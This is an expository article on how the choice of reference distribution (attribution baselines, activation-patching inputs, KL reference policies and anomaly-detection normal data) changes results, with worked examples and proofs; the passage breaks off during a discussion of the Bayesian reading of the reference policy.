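# How the Choice of Reference Distribution Shapes Conclusions in AI Alignment Methods

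## What a reference distribution is and how four methods use one

AI alignment is the field concerned with making AI systems do what their designers and users want. Many of its methods explain a model's output, train a model or detect an unusual input by comparing the case at hand with a reference distribution. A reference distribution is a set of inputs, internal values or outputs, with their probabilities, that represents what is neutral, absent or normal. The simplest kind is a single reference point, such as an all-black image. Researchers often choose the reference out of habit or use a software default, but the same method can give a different result with a different reference.

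For example, a lender might use a model that scores loan applicants from 0 to 1, where higher is better. One applicant scores 0.6, while the average applicant scores 0.4 and the average approved applicant scores 0.8. We would explain the 0.6 by listing the person's strengths if we compared them with all applicants, and their weaknesses if we compared them with approved applicants. Suppose the score is the sum of an income part and a repayment-history part. The applicant has 0.35 for income and 0.25 for history, the average applicant has 0.15 and 0.25, and the average approved applicant has 0.40 and 0.40. Compared with the average applicant, this person scores 0.2 higher, entirely because of income. Compared with the average approved applicant, they score 0.2 lower, with 0.15 of the shortfall due to history and only 0.05 due to income. Both explanations are true of the same model and the same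 person.

Models trained on real lending data behave this way too. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) trained a model to predict default using records from the lending platform Lending Club, so a higher score means a higher predicted risk. They then asked why the model gave 0.28 to a high-income borrower whom it would reject. Against all applicants, whose average was 0.14, the borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00. Against accepted applicants, whose average was 0.05, they contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. These contributions are small, and the number of recently opened accounts contributed most in both comparisons. But a lender who ran only the usual comparison, against all applicants, would have concluded that credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio played no part in the rejection.

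In *Do not explain without context*, Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021) explained one applicant's score by comparing the applicant with three groups in turn: all applicants, people who had defaulted and people who had repaid. The contribution of the applicant's revolving credit use to the prediction had one sign in the comparison with defaulters and the opposite sign in the other two.

American credit rules let lenders choose between reference distributions. When a lender refuses someone on the basis of a scoring system, it must disclose the main reasons, and the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9* describes acceptable ways of picking them. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who had just passed, or furthest below applicants as a whole.

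Each of these comparisons takes a case *c*, a reference *R* and a measure *m*, and returns *m*(*c*, *R*). The result depends on both *c* and *R*, so a statement about *c* that leaves out *R* is incomplete, just as "two hours away" is incomplete without a starting point. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) summarize the choice of reference as "Compared to what?" They count it as one of five choices that determine what this kind of explanation means, and conclude that no feature-attribution method is free of assumptions.

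### The four methods

Feature attribution divides a model's output *f*(*x*) on an input *x* into a contribution from each input feature, such as an applicant's income, a pixel or a word. A model usually cannot run with a feature missing, so the user picks a baseline *x*′, an input that stands for "the feature is absent". Most methods then divide the difference *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′) among the features. Sarpong and Commey list the common baselines: all zeros, the average of the data, examples drawn from the training data, or, for images, a blurred copy.

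When the reference is a whole distribution, a feature's contribution is an average over the distribution's members, so large effects in opposite directions can cancel. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in a certain hour by comparing that hour with the rest of the data. On average, the hour of day contributed 3 rentals and the temperature 47. But when they compared that hour with other hours one at a time, the hour of day had the largest effect of any feature in more than 60 percent of the comparisons. Its average was small because it raised the prediction in some comparisons and lowered it in others.

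Activation patching replaces an activation inside a neural network with its value from another input and measures how the output changes. An activation is a number or vector that the network computes on the way from input to output. Researchers mostly apply patching to language models, which are neural networks that take in text and assign a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Many of the activations of interest come from attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier words to the position where the model makes its prediction. Patching is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

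An example in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on each prompt and stores the activations from the Eiffel Tower run. The experimenter then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing one attention head's activation with the stored value, and checks how much the probability of "Paris" rises. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the swap can work in either direction. Moving the Eiffel Tower value into the Colosseum run tests whether that head is enough to restore the answer, and the reverse swap tests whether the model needs it.

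The reference here is the altered prompt, or whatever else supplies the replacement value (some researchers use zero, noise or an average). The choice of reference affects which heads seem important. Both prompts here are in English and ask where a landmark is, so a head that registers "this is a question about a place" does the same thing in both runs. Patching it changes nothing, and it seems to play no role. If the second prompt had asked about the price of bread, the same head might seem essential. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, state that replacement values from other prompts, or averages over them, delete the information that varies across the reference and keep the information that is constant. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of how language models answer multiple-choice questions, uses this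 effect by swapping the symbol of the correct answer in one kind of altered prompt and its content in another, so that patching can trace the two separately.

KL-regularised training uses a reference to change a model. For this purpose a language model is a policy, a probability distribution π(*y*|*x*) over responses *y* to each prompt *x*. Developers who train on human feedback usually begin with a reward model, a second network that learns from people's judgements to score responses. They then adjust the policy so that its responses score higher. Pushed too far, this spoils the model: Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mentions repeated text, sudden changes of language and plausible-looking mathematics with badly wrong answers. So the developers subtract a penalty and maximise

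average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference policy, a fixed model from which training penalises departure, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another:

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*y*) log [*P*(*y*) / *Q*(*y*)].

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the trained policy gives them 0.5 each. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the trained policy from the reference is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. The divergence of the reference from the trained policy is about 0.37, so the order matters and the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The penalty uses the first order and, as Lambert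 notes, is large when the trained policy puts a lot of probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference. The penalty for a given trained policy therefore depends on the reference. If the reference had also given each response 0.5, the penalty in this example would be zero.

Anomaly detection scores an input by how unusual it is compared with normal data. A monitor trained on adults in general would flag a resting heart rate of 45 beats a minute, but one trained on endurance athletes would not, because that rate is common among them. In work on AI systems, the normal data are often a trusted set, meaning examples that the developers take to be sound, and the detector flags inputs or activations that differ from them.

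*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) examines a common method that estimates the probability density of the normal data and flags any input whose density falls below a threshold. The threshold is chosen so that, for example, 95 percent of normal data pass. A variant flags inputs whose log-density is far from the average in either direction. Even when the distribution is known exactly, the 95 percent figure does not determine which inputs to flag because, as Le Lan and Dinh point out, there are infinitely many ways to cut off the remaining 5 percent. For a bell curve, that 5 percent could be the two tails, the upper tail alone, or a thin strip around the middle. Few people would call the middle of a bell curve anomalous, but that judgement comes from outside the data.

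### What the reference shapes

Attribution and patching leave the model unchanged, and the reference shapes a claim about it. Anyone who doubts the claim can recompute it with another reference, and two different results may both be correct. Woźnica and colleagues took a model that predicts footballers' market value and measured how much a goalkeeper's reflexes contributed to his predicted value. The contribution was large and positive when he was compared with all players, smaller when he was compared with other goalkeepers, and negative when he was compared with the most highly valued goalkeepers. All three results are correct, but it would be a mistake to conclude from the negative one that the model predicts lower values for better reflexes.

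In training, the reference shapes the model itself. Finding out what a different reference policy would have done requires training another model and comparing how the two behave. The choice of reference has to be justified by the models it produces, because there is no fixed object that the reference could represent accurately or inaccurately.

In anomaly detection, the reference distribution affects which cases people examine. A poor one causes false alarms or, worse, missed anomalies. Developers can count both kinds of error if they have examples of the anomalies they fear, but they have no examples of failures that nobody has seen yet.

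### A free choice, and often a hidden one

The reference is a degree of freedom when it has several defensible values, no agreed rule selects among them, and the results differ. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points, but the choice between them doesn't matter because a formula converts one reading into the other. Attributions computed against different references can't be converted this way. Merrick and Taly describe a hypothetical hiring model that recommends every man and no woman, with data in which 90 percent of applicants are men. Comparing a male applicant with those data gives sex a contribution of 0.10, because the average recommendation is already 0.9. Comparing him with an evenly mixed set gives 0.50. An auditor looking for discrimination might well overlook the first number but investigate the second.

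For patching, Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that the kind of replacement value can change which circuit researchers find. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections said to produce a given behaviour. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier papers on such experiments across six choices, one of which was the replacement value. No two papers used the same procedure overall, but six took replacement values from another prompt, which can be chosen in many ways, and the seventh used an average.

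Each reference answers a different question, so knowing the question helps in choosing a reference, but it does not always determine the choice. Merrick and Taly lean toward choosing the reference to fit the question. They want the person seeking the explanation to choose the references consciously, and they object to treating them as an "implementation detail". This is good advice for the loan applicant, but "why was I refused?" does not specify whether to compare the applicant with everyone who was approved or with those who barely passed. For a photograph or an attention head, there is often no everyday question to guide the choice. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, a study of image classifiers, treats the baseline as a hyperparameter, a setting the user must pick before running the method, and finds that comparing baselines quantitatively remains difficult.

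A reference is hidden if someone can obtain a result and pass it on without naming the reference. Software defaults make this easy. According to the manual page *Integrated Gradients*, Captum's implementation of this attribution method for neural networks uses a baseline of zero for every feature if the user supplies none. What zero means depends on how somebody prepared the data. If they rescaled incomes so that the average is zero, the baseline is a person of average income, and if they left incomes in dollars, it is a person with no income. SHAP, another attribution library, has a mode for tree-based models that requires no background dataset, according to its documentation. Instead, it uses the number of training examples that went down each branch as the background.

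Training software has defaults of the same kind. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documents a tool for direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse responses, relative to a reference policy but without a separate reward model. If the user names no reference, the tool uses the model as it was before training. Convention also guides the choice. Lambert reports that the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model, which developers have already trained to follow requests, and sometimes an earlier checkpoint, a copy saved partway through reinforcement learning.

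Some developers now drop the penalty. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, which covers a reinforcement-learning method popular for teaching models to reason, sets β to zero by default and describes leaving the term out as common practice. Lambert, writing about training on human feedback, reports that most implementations still include the penalty as of 2026, so whether developers keep it seems to depend on the kind of training. Setting β to zero removes the reference from the formula, but the reference may still affect the outcome. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which many policies would do well on a new task, and reinforcement learning tended to settle on ones close in KL divergence to the model it started from.

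The reference is hardest to see when people think a method has none. Users of density-based anomaly detection must first choose how to represent the data, for instance as raw pixels or as features from another network, and the density of a given input depends on that choice. They rarely justify it. Le Lan and Dinh observe that people regard the method as using no explicit prior knowledge and identifying unusual inputs from the data alone.

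## What is proved about baselines in feature attribution

Most of the mathematics of feature attribution concerns two methods, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value. The theorems limit how a method may divide credit for a given baseline, but they do not identify a correct baseline.

### Two methods and three kinds of absence

Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from the baseline *x*′ to the input *x* and adds up each feature's effect along the way. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the contribution of feature *i* as

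IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ (*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) dα.

The derivative ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ measures how fast the output changes when only feature *i* changes. The integral averages that rate over the line, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the change in feature *i* along the line. In practice, a computer approximates the integral by averaging the derivative at 20 to 300 points.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among the players. Here the players are features that join one at a time. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's output when only the features in the set *S* are present. A feature's Shapley value is the rise in *v* when it joins, averaged over all possible orders of joining:

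φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] · [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)].

The sum runs over all sets *S* of the other features, and *n* is the number of features. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

Someone still has to decide what *v*(*S*) means when some features are absent. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compare three definitions:

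- **Fixed baseline:** the absent features take their values from a single input *x*′, so *v*(*S*) = *f*(*x*_S, *x*′_rest).
- **Interventional:** the absent features take their values from cases drawn at random from a reference distribution, and *v*(*S*) is the average output, E[*f*(*x*_S, *X*_rest)].
- **Conditional:** *v*(*S*) is the average output over cases that match the input on the features in *S*, or E[*f*(*X*) | *X*_S = *x*_S].

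Suppose a lender's model uses income and home ownership, and we want to remove home ownership from the model's input for a high-income applicant. The interventional definition replaces the applicant's ownership status with that of applicants in general, and the conditional definition replaces it with that of applicants with the same income.

### Completeness and a worked example

In both methods, the contributions add up to the difference between the output and the reference output. This property is called completeness, or efficiency in game theory. It holds for the Shapley value because the successive changes in *v* cancel except at the ends, leaving *v*(all features) − *v*(no features). This difference is *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′) with a fixed baseline, and *f*(*x*) minus the average output with the other two definitions. For Integrated Gradients, completeness follows from the fundamental theorem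 of calculus, applied along the line.

Every complete attribution method explains the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline, and the feature contributions add up to that difference. If two baselines have different outputs, the contributions must have different totals, so at least one contribution must change.

The function *f* = *x*₁ · *x*₂ outputs 6 at the input (2, 3). With the baseline (0, 0), the line from baseline to input runs through the points (2α, 3α). The derivative with respect to *x*₁ is *x*₂, which averages 1.5 along the line, and *x*₁ increases by 2, so its contribution is 3. The contribution of *x*₂ is also 3. The Shapley calculation gives the same answer. The feature changed first from its baseline value adds nothing, because the other is still zero, and the feature changed second adds 6, so each gets 3 when averaged over the two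 orders.

With the baseline (4, 1), the output starts at 4 and the contributions must sum to 2. *x*₁ falls from 4 to 2 while *x*₂ averages 2, so *x*₁ contributes −4. *x*₂ rises from 1 to 3 while *x*₁ averages 3, so *x*₂ contributes 6. For the Shapley value, *x*₁ adds −2 if it changes first (the output goes from 4 to 2) and −6 if it changes second (from 12 to 6), which averages to −4. *x*₂ adds 8 if it changes first and 4 if it changes second, which averages to 6.

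| Baseline | Baseline output | Contribution of *x*₁ | Contribution of *x*₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (4, 1) | 4 | −4 | 6 | 2 |

The two methods agree on every number, but the sign for *x*₁ still flips when the baseline changes. The −4 is the change in output attributed to *x*₁ being lower than its baseline value. It does not mean that increasing *x*₁ would lower the output; at (2, 3), each unit added to *x*₁ raises the output by 3.

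*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes attribution as splitting the output difference into terms that belong to one feature and interaction terms that several features share. In the product example, each feature gets its own term plus half of the interaction. The baseline affects how much of the output difference counts as interaction. From (0, 0), neither feature has any effect alone and the interaction contributes 6. From (4, 1), *x*₁ alone contributes −2, *x*₂ alone contributes 8, and the interaction contributes −4.

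Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can give different attributions. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan compare them on min(*x*₁, *x*₂), the smaller of two numbers, at the input (1, 3) with the baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to *x*₁, because *x*₁ is the smaller number along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value attributes ½ to each feature. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

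### Correlated features

When features are correlated, interventional and conditional values can conflict. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give a simple example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. Two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are always equal and take the values 0 and 1 with equal probability. The model is *f* = *x*₁, so it does not use *x*₂. At the input (1, 1) the output is 1 and the average output is ½, so the contributions must sum to ½. The interventional values are ½ for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂, while the conditional values are ¼ each. In the conditional case, adding *x*₂ first leaves only cases where *x*₁ is also 1, which raises the average output from ½ to 1. Adding *x*₂ second changes nothing, so its contribution averaged over the two orders is ¼.

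Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional values are right because a program's inputs cause its output, however the corresponding features are related in the world. When an experimenter sets one input and leaves the others alone, the others keep their ordinary joint distribution, and the interventional average is taken over that distribution. This argument doesn't depend on why income and home ownership go together. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that conditional values can also mislead an auditor. If a lender has removed a forbidden feature from a model, conditional values may still give that feature a large contribution, and the auditor may conclude that the model uses it. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes, and it used only three of the ten features. Conditional values also gave contributions to the other seven.

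*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) makes the best case for conditional values. Interventional averages combine feature values from different cases, which can produce inputs that never occur, such as (1, 0) in the example above. Training does not include such inputs, so a network's outputs on them may be close to arbitrary. Interventional values can also differ between models that agree on all real data. The model *g* = *x*₂ gives the same output as *f* = *x*₁ whenever the features are equal, but its interventional values give all the credit to *x*₂.

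Frye and colleagues showed why this could matter in practice. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it with a penalty for depending on sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5 percent of the data, but the interventional value for sex fell to zero. The conditional values of the two networks remained similar.

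In another test, the researchers generated 10,000 cases with 20 features each. In a normal case, all the features are close to 0 or all are close to 1, while in an outlier the first five features have the opposite value from the rest. A detector separated the two kinds perfectly. The researchers counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong if it did not give those five features the five largest values. Interventional explanations were wrong a quarter of the time with very little noise and two-thirds of the time with the most noise, while conditional ones were wrong far less often. The interventional errors arose because combining a normal case near 0 with a normal case near 1 produces an artificial outlier. The criterion somewhat favours conditional values because it is based on how the data were generated, but most people who ask why a case was flagged would want those five features in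 the answer.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the purpose. Interventional values are true to the model, because a feature gets credit only if the model uses it. Conditional values are true to the data, because features that carry the same information share the credit. In their example with three features, the model is *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + 3*x*₃, each feature averages 0, and the input is (1, 1, 1). The interventional values are 1, 2 and 3. If *x*₂ and *x*₃ are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the conditional values are 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2, so *x*₂ and *x*₃ get about 2.5 each when they are nearly identical.

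They tested each kind of value on a task meant to suit it. With loan data, they reset applicants' highest-ranked features to the average, and the predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. That result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is its coefficient times its difference from the average, which is exactly how much the prediction changes when the feature is reset. The test also does not address Frye and colleagues' objection to unrealistic inputs. Such inputs do no harm in a linear model, where interventional values depend on the reference data only through each feature's average.

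For the other task, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a linear model that uses as few genes as possible. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values. But they got a similar improvement from interventional values by instead fitting a linear model that spreads its weight over correlated genes. This took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. For scientific discovery, then, changing the model may be better than changing the reference.

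Later work has mostly kept this division. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends interventional values for explaining a model and conditional values for exploring relationships in data, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the choice in the same terms. Neither kind of value measures what would happen if someone changed the feature in the world. For example, a person who earns more may also pay off debts, but an interventional value for income leaves that out because it changes only one input to the model. *Null importance* (2026) treats the effect of changing a feature in the world as a separate question, and counts a feature as causally irrelevant only if setting it to any value leaves the distribution of the outcome unchanged.

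Conditional values also require estimates of the conditional distributions, which are difficult to obtain in practice. If an applicant's income appears nowhere else in the data, the only matching case is the applicant. Sundararajan and Najmi show that when every feature value is unique in this way, all features receive equal credit, whatever the model. Analysts can count nearby cases as matches, but the values then depend on how near a case must be to count.

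Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the two kinds of value are equal when the features are independent. Knowing some features then reveals nothing about the others, so the conditional and ordinary distributions are the same. When features are correlated, treating them as a group can remove some of the disagreement. In the example with two identical features, both approaches give the pair ½ in total and differ only in how they divide it, so they agree if the pair is treated as one feature. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that contributions from single features cannot represent some very simple functions of correlated features, and recommends giving credit to groups for that reason. Grouping works less well when every feature is somewhat correlated with every other, as in a photograph.

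### Attempts to derive a correct baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan justified Integrated Gradients with axioms, properties that any reasonable method should have. Besides completeness, the axioms require that a feature the model does not use gets zero attribution, and that two networks computing the same function get the same attributions. They also require that the attributions of a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the models' attributions, and that interchangeable features with equal values get equal credit. The three claimed that only methods following paths from the baseline to the input satisfy the main axioms, and that the straight line is the only single path that treats interchangeable features equally.

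Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found that the claim about paths fails as stated. The original proof borrowed a cost-sharing theorem that assumes total cost never falls as demand rises, but a network's output can fall as a feature increases. They repaired the result by adding an axiom that excludes negative contributions when the model's output never decreases on the way from the baseline to the input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, gave four sets of axioms that each single out integrated gradients.

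All these theorems take the baseline as given. For example, one of Sundararajan and Najmi's axioms requires attributions to stay the same when the user converts a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit. They stay the same only if the user also converts the baseline, and a software default of zero remains zero in either unit.

**Neutral outputs.** Sundararajan, Taly and Yan recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that the contributions divide up the output itself. This assumes that such an input exists and that, if there are several, there is a reason to prefer one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, note that even an input of zero may not qualify, since the function *x* + 1 gives an output of 1 there. They also mention a cubic that is zero at 1, 2 and 3. The choice among those three doesn't change the attribution,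 because completeness gives the whole output to the only feature. But in the product example, the baselines (0, 0) and (0, 10) both have an output of zero, yet (0, 0) gives contributions of 3 and 3, while (0, 10) gives 13 and −7.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan ask that a baseline contain no signal as well as produce a neutral output. A tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can give it a score of zero for "elephant", but if that picture were the baseline, traces of it would appear in the attributions. They acknowledge that both a black image and random noise contain no signal, and they prefer black partly because it gives cleaner pictures of the attributions. Lundstrom and colleagues illustrate a defect of the black baseline with a photograph of a blackbird. A black pixel does not differ from the baseline, so the factor *x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′ is zero and the pixel's attribution is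 zero, even if the model identifies the bird by its colour.

Expected gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, usually drawn from the training data. Lundstrom and colleagues report that Erion and colleagues proposed it because all-black and all-white images are unlike the images a network has learned from. The contributions sum to *f*(*x*) minus the average output over those baselines. Lundstrom and colleagues also show that the usual axioms have counterparts for distributions of baselines.

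The method assumes that the chosen data represent the right comparison. If half the data in the product example are at (0, 0) and half at (4, 1), the contributions are the averages of those in the table, −0.5 and 4.5. The contribution of *x*₁ changes from positive to negative once more than three-sevenths of the data are at (4, 1). Averaging makes the result depend less on any single baseline, but changing the mix of data can still reverse a sign. The straight lines can also pass through unrealistic inputs, even when both ends are real photographs.

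Liu and colleagues also average over several baselines, which they build by copying random parts of the input into a default image. The user still has to supply the default image.

In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) define the reference as the prediction that gives each of a classifier's *C* classes a probability of 1/*C*, which they take to mean "no evidence". The algorithm starts at the input and changes it step by step so that the model's predictions approach this uniform distribution. The predictions are meant to follow the shortest route in a standard geometry of probability distributions. In this geometry, taking the square root of every probability places each distribution on a sphere, and the shortest route is an arc of a great circle. The algorithm adds up the gradients along the way, as Integrated Gradients does.

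This removes the need to choose between black and noise baselines, but it assumes that a uniform prediction is neutral. Whether it is depends on the list of classes. If the labels include 100 breeds of dog and one kind of teapot, the uniform prediction makes a dog 100 times as likely as a teapot. Martino and Tschiatschek accept that other references, such as a tie between two classes, may suit other purposes.

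The method also ends at a particular image, though the choice of that image is now less visible. Apart from numerical error, the contributions add up to the difference between the input's score and the score of the image the algorithm reaches, whether or not the prediction there is uniform. That image depends on the starting image, the limits on step size and the settings that keep the image smooth. In tests on six image classifiers, the method had the best average on one quality measure for five of them, but an older method that blurs the image did better on two other measures. The tests therefore do not establish that the uniform prediction is the correct reference.

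### The impossibility theorem

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed slightly. An applicant may want to know whether to raise or lower some figure, and a developer may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2022) proves that a large class of methods cannot reliably answer such questions.

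Fix an input *x*, a feature *j*, a baseline or reference distribution, and an interval from *x*ⱼ − δ to *x*ⱼ + δ. Suppose the output follows one of two known patterns as feature *j* moves through this interval, for example rising or falling. A user sees only the attributions and has to decide which pattern the model follows. Specificity is the probability that the user accepts the first pattern when it is the true one, and sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the second is true. Both are for the worst case among the possible models. The theorem is that

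specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A user who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin achieves exactly 1. The result holds for any way of drawing a conclusion from the attributions, under three conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets what its own function would give it alone.
- Feature *j* can take values beyond both ends of the interval, and the baseline or reference distribution has some probability there.
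- The possible models include ones that follow either pattern inside the interval and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Integrated Gradients and the interventional Shapley value are complete and linear. When features are correlated, conditional Shapley values can give credit to a feature that the model does not use, so they are not linear in the sense the theorem requires, and the theorem does not cover them. They are no safer for this purpose, because a positive contribution does not even show that the feature affects the output.

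The proof depends on the baseline. If a model uses only feature *j*, then by completeness and linearity, the feature's contribution is the output at *x* minus the average output over the reference distribution. Changing the model far from *x*, where the reference distribution has some probability, can therefore give the contribution any value without changing the model near *x*. For example, suppose the input is 2 and the baseline is 0. One model is *x*/2. Another rises from 0 to 2 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then falls by 1 for each further unit. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so both give the feature a contribution of 1, even though the first is rising near the input and the second is falling.

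A positive contribution therefore does not imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a zero contribution does not imply that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise an analysis of cancer trials for concluding from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility rules had no effect on survival results. The theorem shows only that the values could not establish this conclusion, not that it was false.

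The theorem is about what a user can infer from attribution results. Sarpong and Commey instead summarize it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but Integrated Gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity. The theorem also doesn't change the original question, because the contributions still divide the difference between the output and the reference output, as completeness requires.

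The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also give two reasons to doubt that attributions are informative about the models people actually train. They prove that for the simple models *ax*ⁿ − *x*, with *a* drawn from a bell curve and a suitable baseline, the sign of the contribution gives the wrong local direction between 25 and 50 percent of the time. They also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and found that Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing on almost every task. The image tests treated single pixels as features, which makes them hard for any method, and the simpler methods tested did no better there. On some of the tabular datasets, methods that use only the model's behavior near the input did much better than guessing.

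Some questions about small changes to a feature have reliable answers. In a linear model, dividing a feature's contribution by its distance from the baseline gives its exact effect per unit. In any smooth model, the gradient at the input is enough to estimate the effect of a small enough change, without a baseline. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with different values of the feature. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether changing ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, by 5 percent moves the output by more than 1 percent. If the output never changes faster than the input, the test would produce no false positives and would detect a real effect more than 90 percent of the time.

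## What is proved about the reference policy in KL-regularised training

The theorems about feature attribution are proved for a given baseline, and most theorems about KL-regularised training for a given reference policy. But the training objective has a known solution, so we can calculate exactly how changing the reference policy changes the optimal policy.

### The optimal policy

For a single prompt, where response *y* has reward *r*(*y*), the training objective written out in full is

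Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) log [π(*y*) / π_ref(*y*)].

Since *r*(*y*) equals β log exp(*r*(*y*)/β), the two sums combine into one:

−β Σ π(*y*) log [π(*y*) / (π_ref(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β))].

The expression in the inner denominator would be a probability distribution if it added up to 1. Dividing it by its total, *Z* = Σ π_ref(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β), turns it into one:

π*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*.

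The objective equals β log *Z* − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second lowers the total unless π equals π*, so π* is the only optimal policy. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) states this classical result in the same form, and *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the same policy with calculus.

For two responses, the formula multiplies the reference policy's odds by exp(reward difference / β). If the better response has a reward of 1, the worse one has a reward of 0, and β is 0.5, the multiplier is e², or about 7.39, for any reference policy.

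| Reference probability of the better response | Reference odds | Optimal odds | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 7.39 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.821 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 0.00100 | 0.00740 | 0.7% |

With the third reference, the better response remains rare even if training works perfectly. Developers could raise its probability to 88 percent by lowering β to about 0.11, but the same β would raise the first model's probability of giving the better response to 99.99 percent.

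Changing the reference has the same effect as changing the reward. If both references give every response nonzero probability, replacing π_ref with π′_ref leads to the same optimum as keeping π_ref and adding β log [π′_ref(*y*) / π_ref(*y*)] to the reward. In the example, moving from the 50 percent reference to the 0.1 percent one lowers the better response's reward by about 3.45 relative to the worse one's, so its lead of 1 becomes a deficit of 2.45. Developers who accept a default reference therefore let it set part of the objective, even if they design the reward carefully.

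A response with zero probability under the reference can never appear in the optimal policy, because zero times any finite number is zero. Language models rarely give a token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of exactly zero, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, notes that a whole sequence's probability can still be extremely small. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in one response is a tenth as likely as the matching token in another. The first response is then 10¹⁰⁰ times less likely under the reference, and if β is 0.5, it needs a reward advantage of about 115 to be as likely as the second under the optimal policy.

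These results describe the optimum, which real training only approximates. Developers can't list every possible response, and a training run that never samples a good response can't reinforce it.

### Two readings of the reference

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior and exp(*r*(*y*)/β) as the likelihood. Suppose exp(*r*(*y*)/β) is the probability that a reader accepts response *y*. Then π* is the distribution of the reference's responses, given that the reader accepts them. We could sample from it without training by drawing responses from the reference and discarding those the reader rejects.

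On this Bayesian reading, the reference represents how often each response should appear before anyone considers the reward, and the penalty belongs in the objective even if the reward is perfect.

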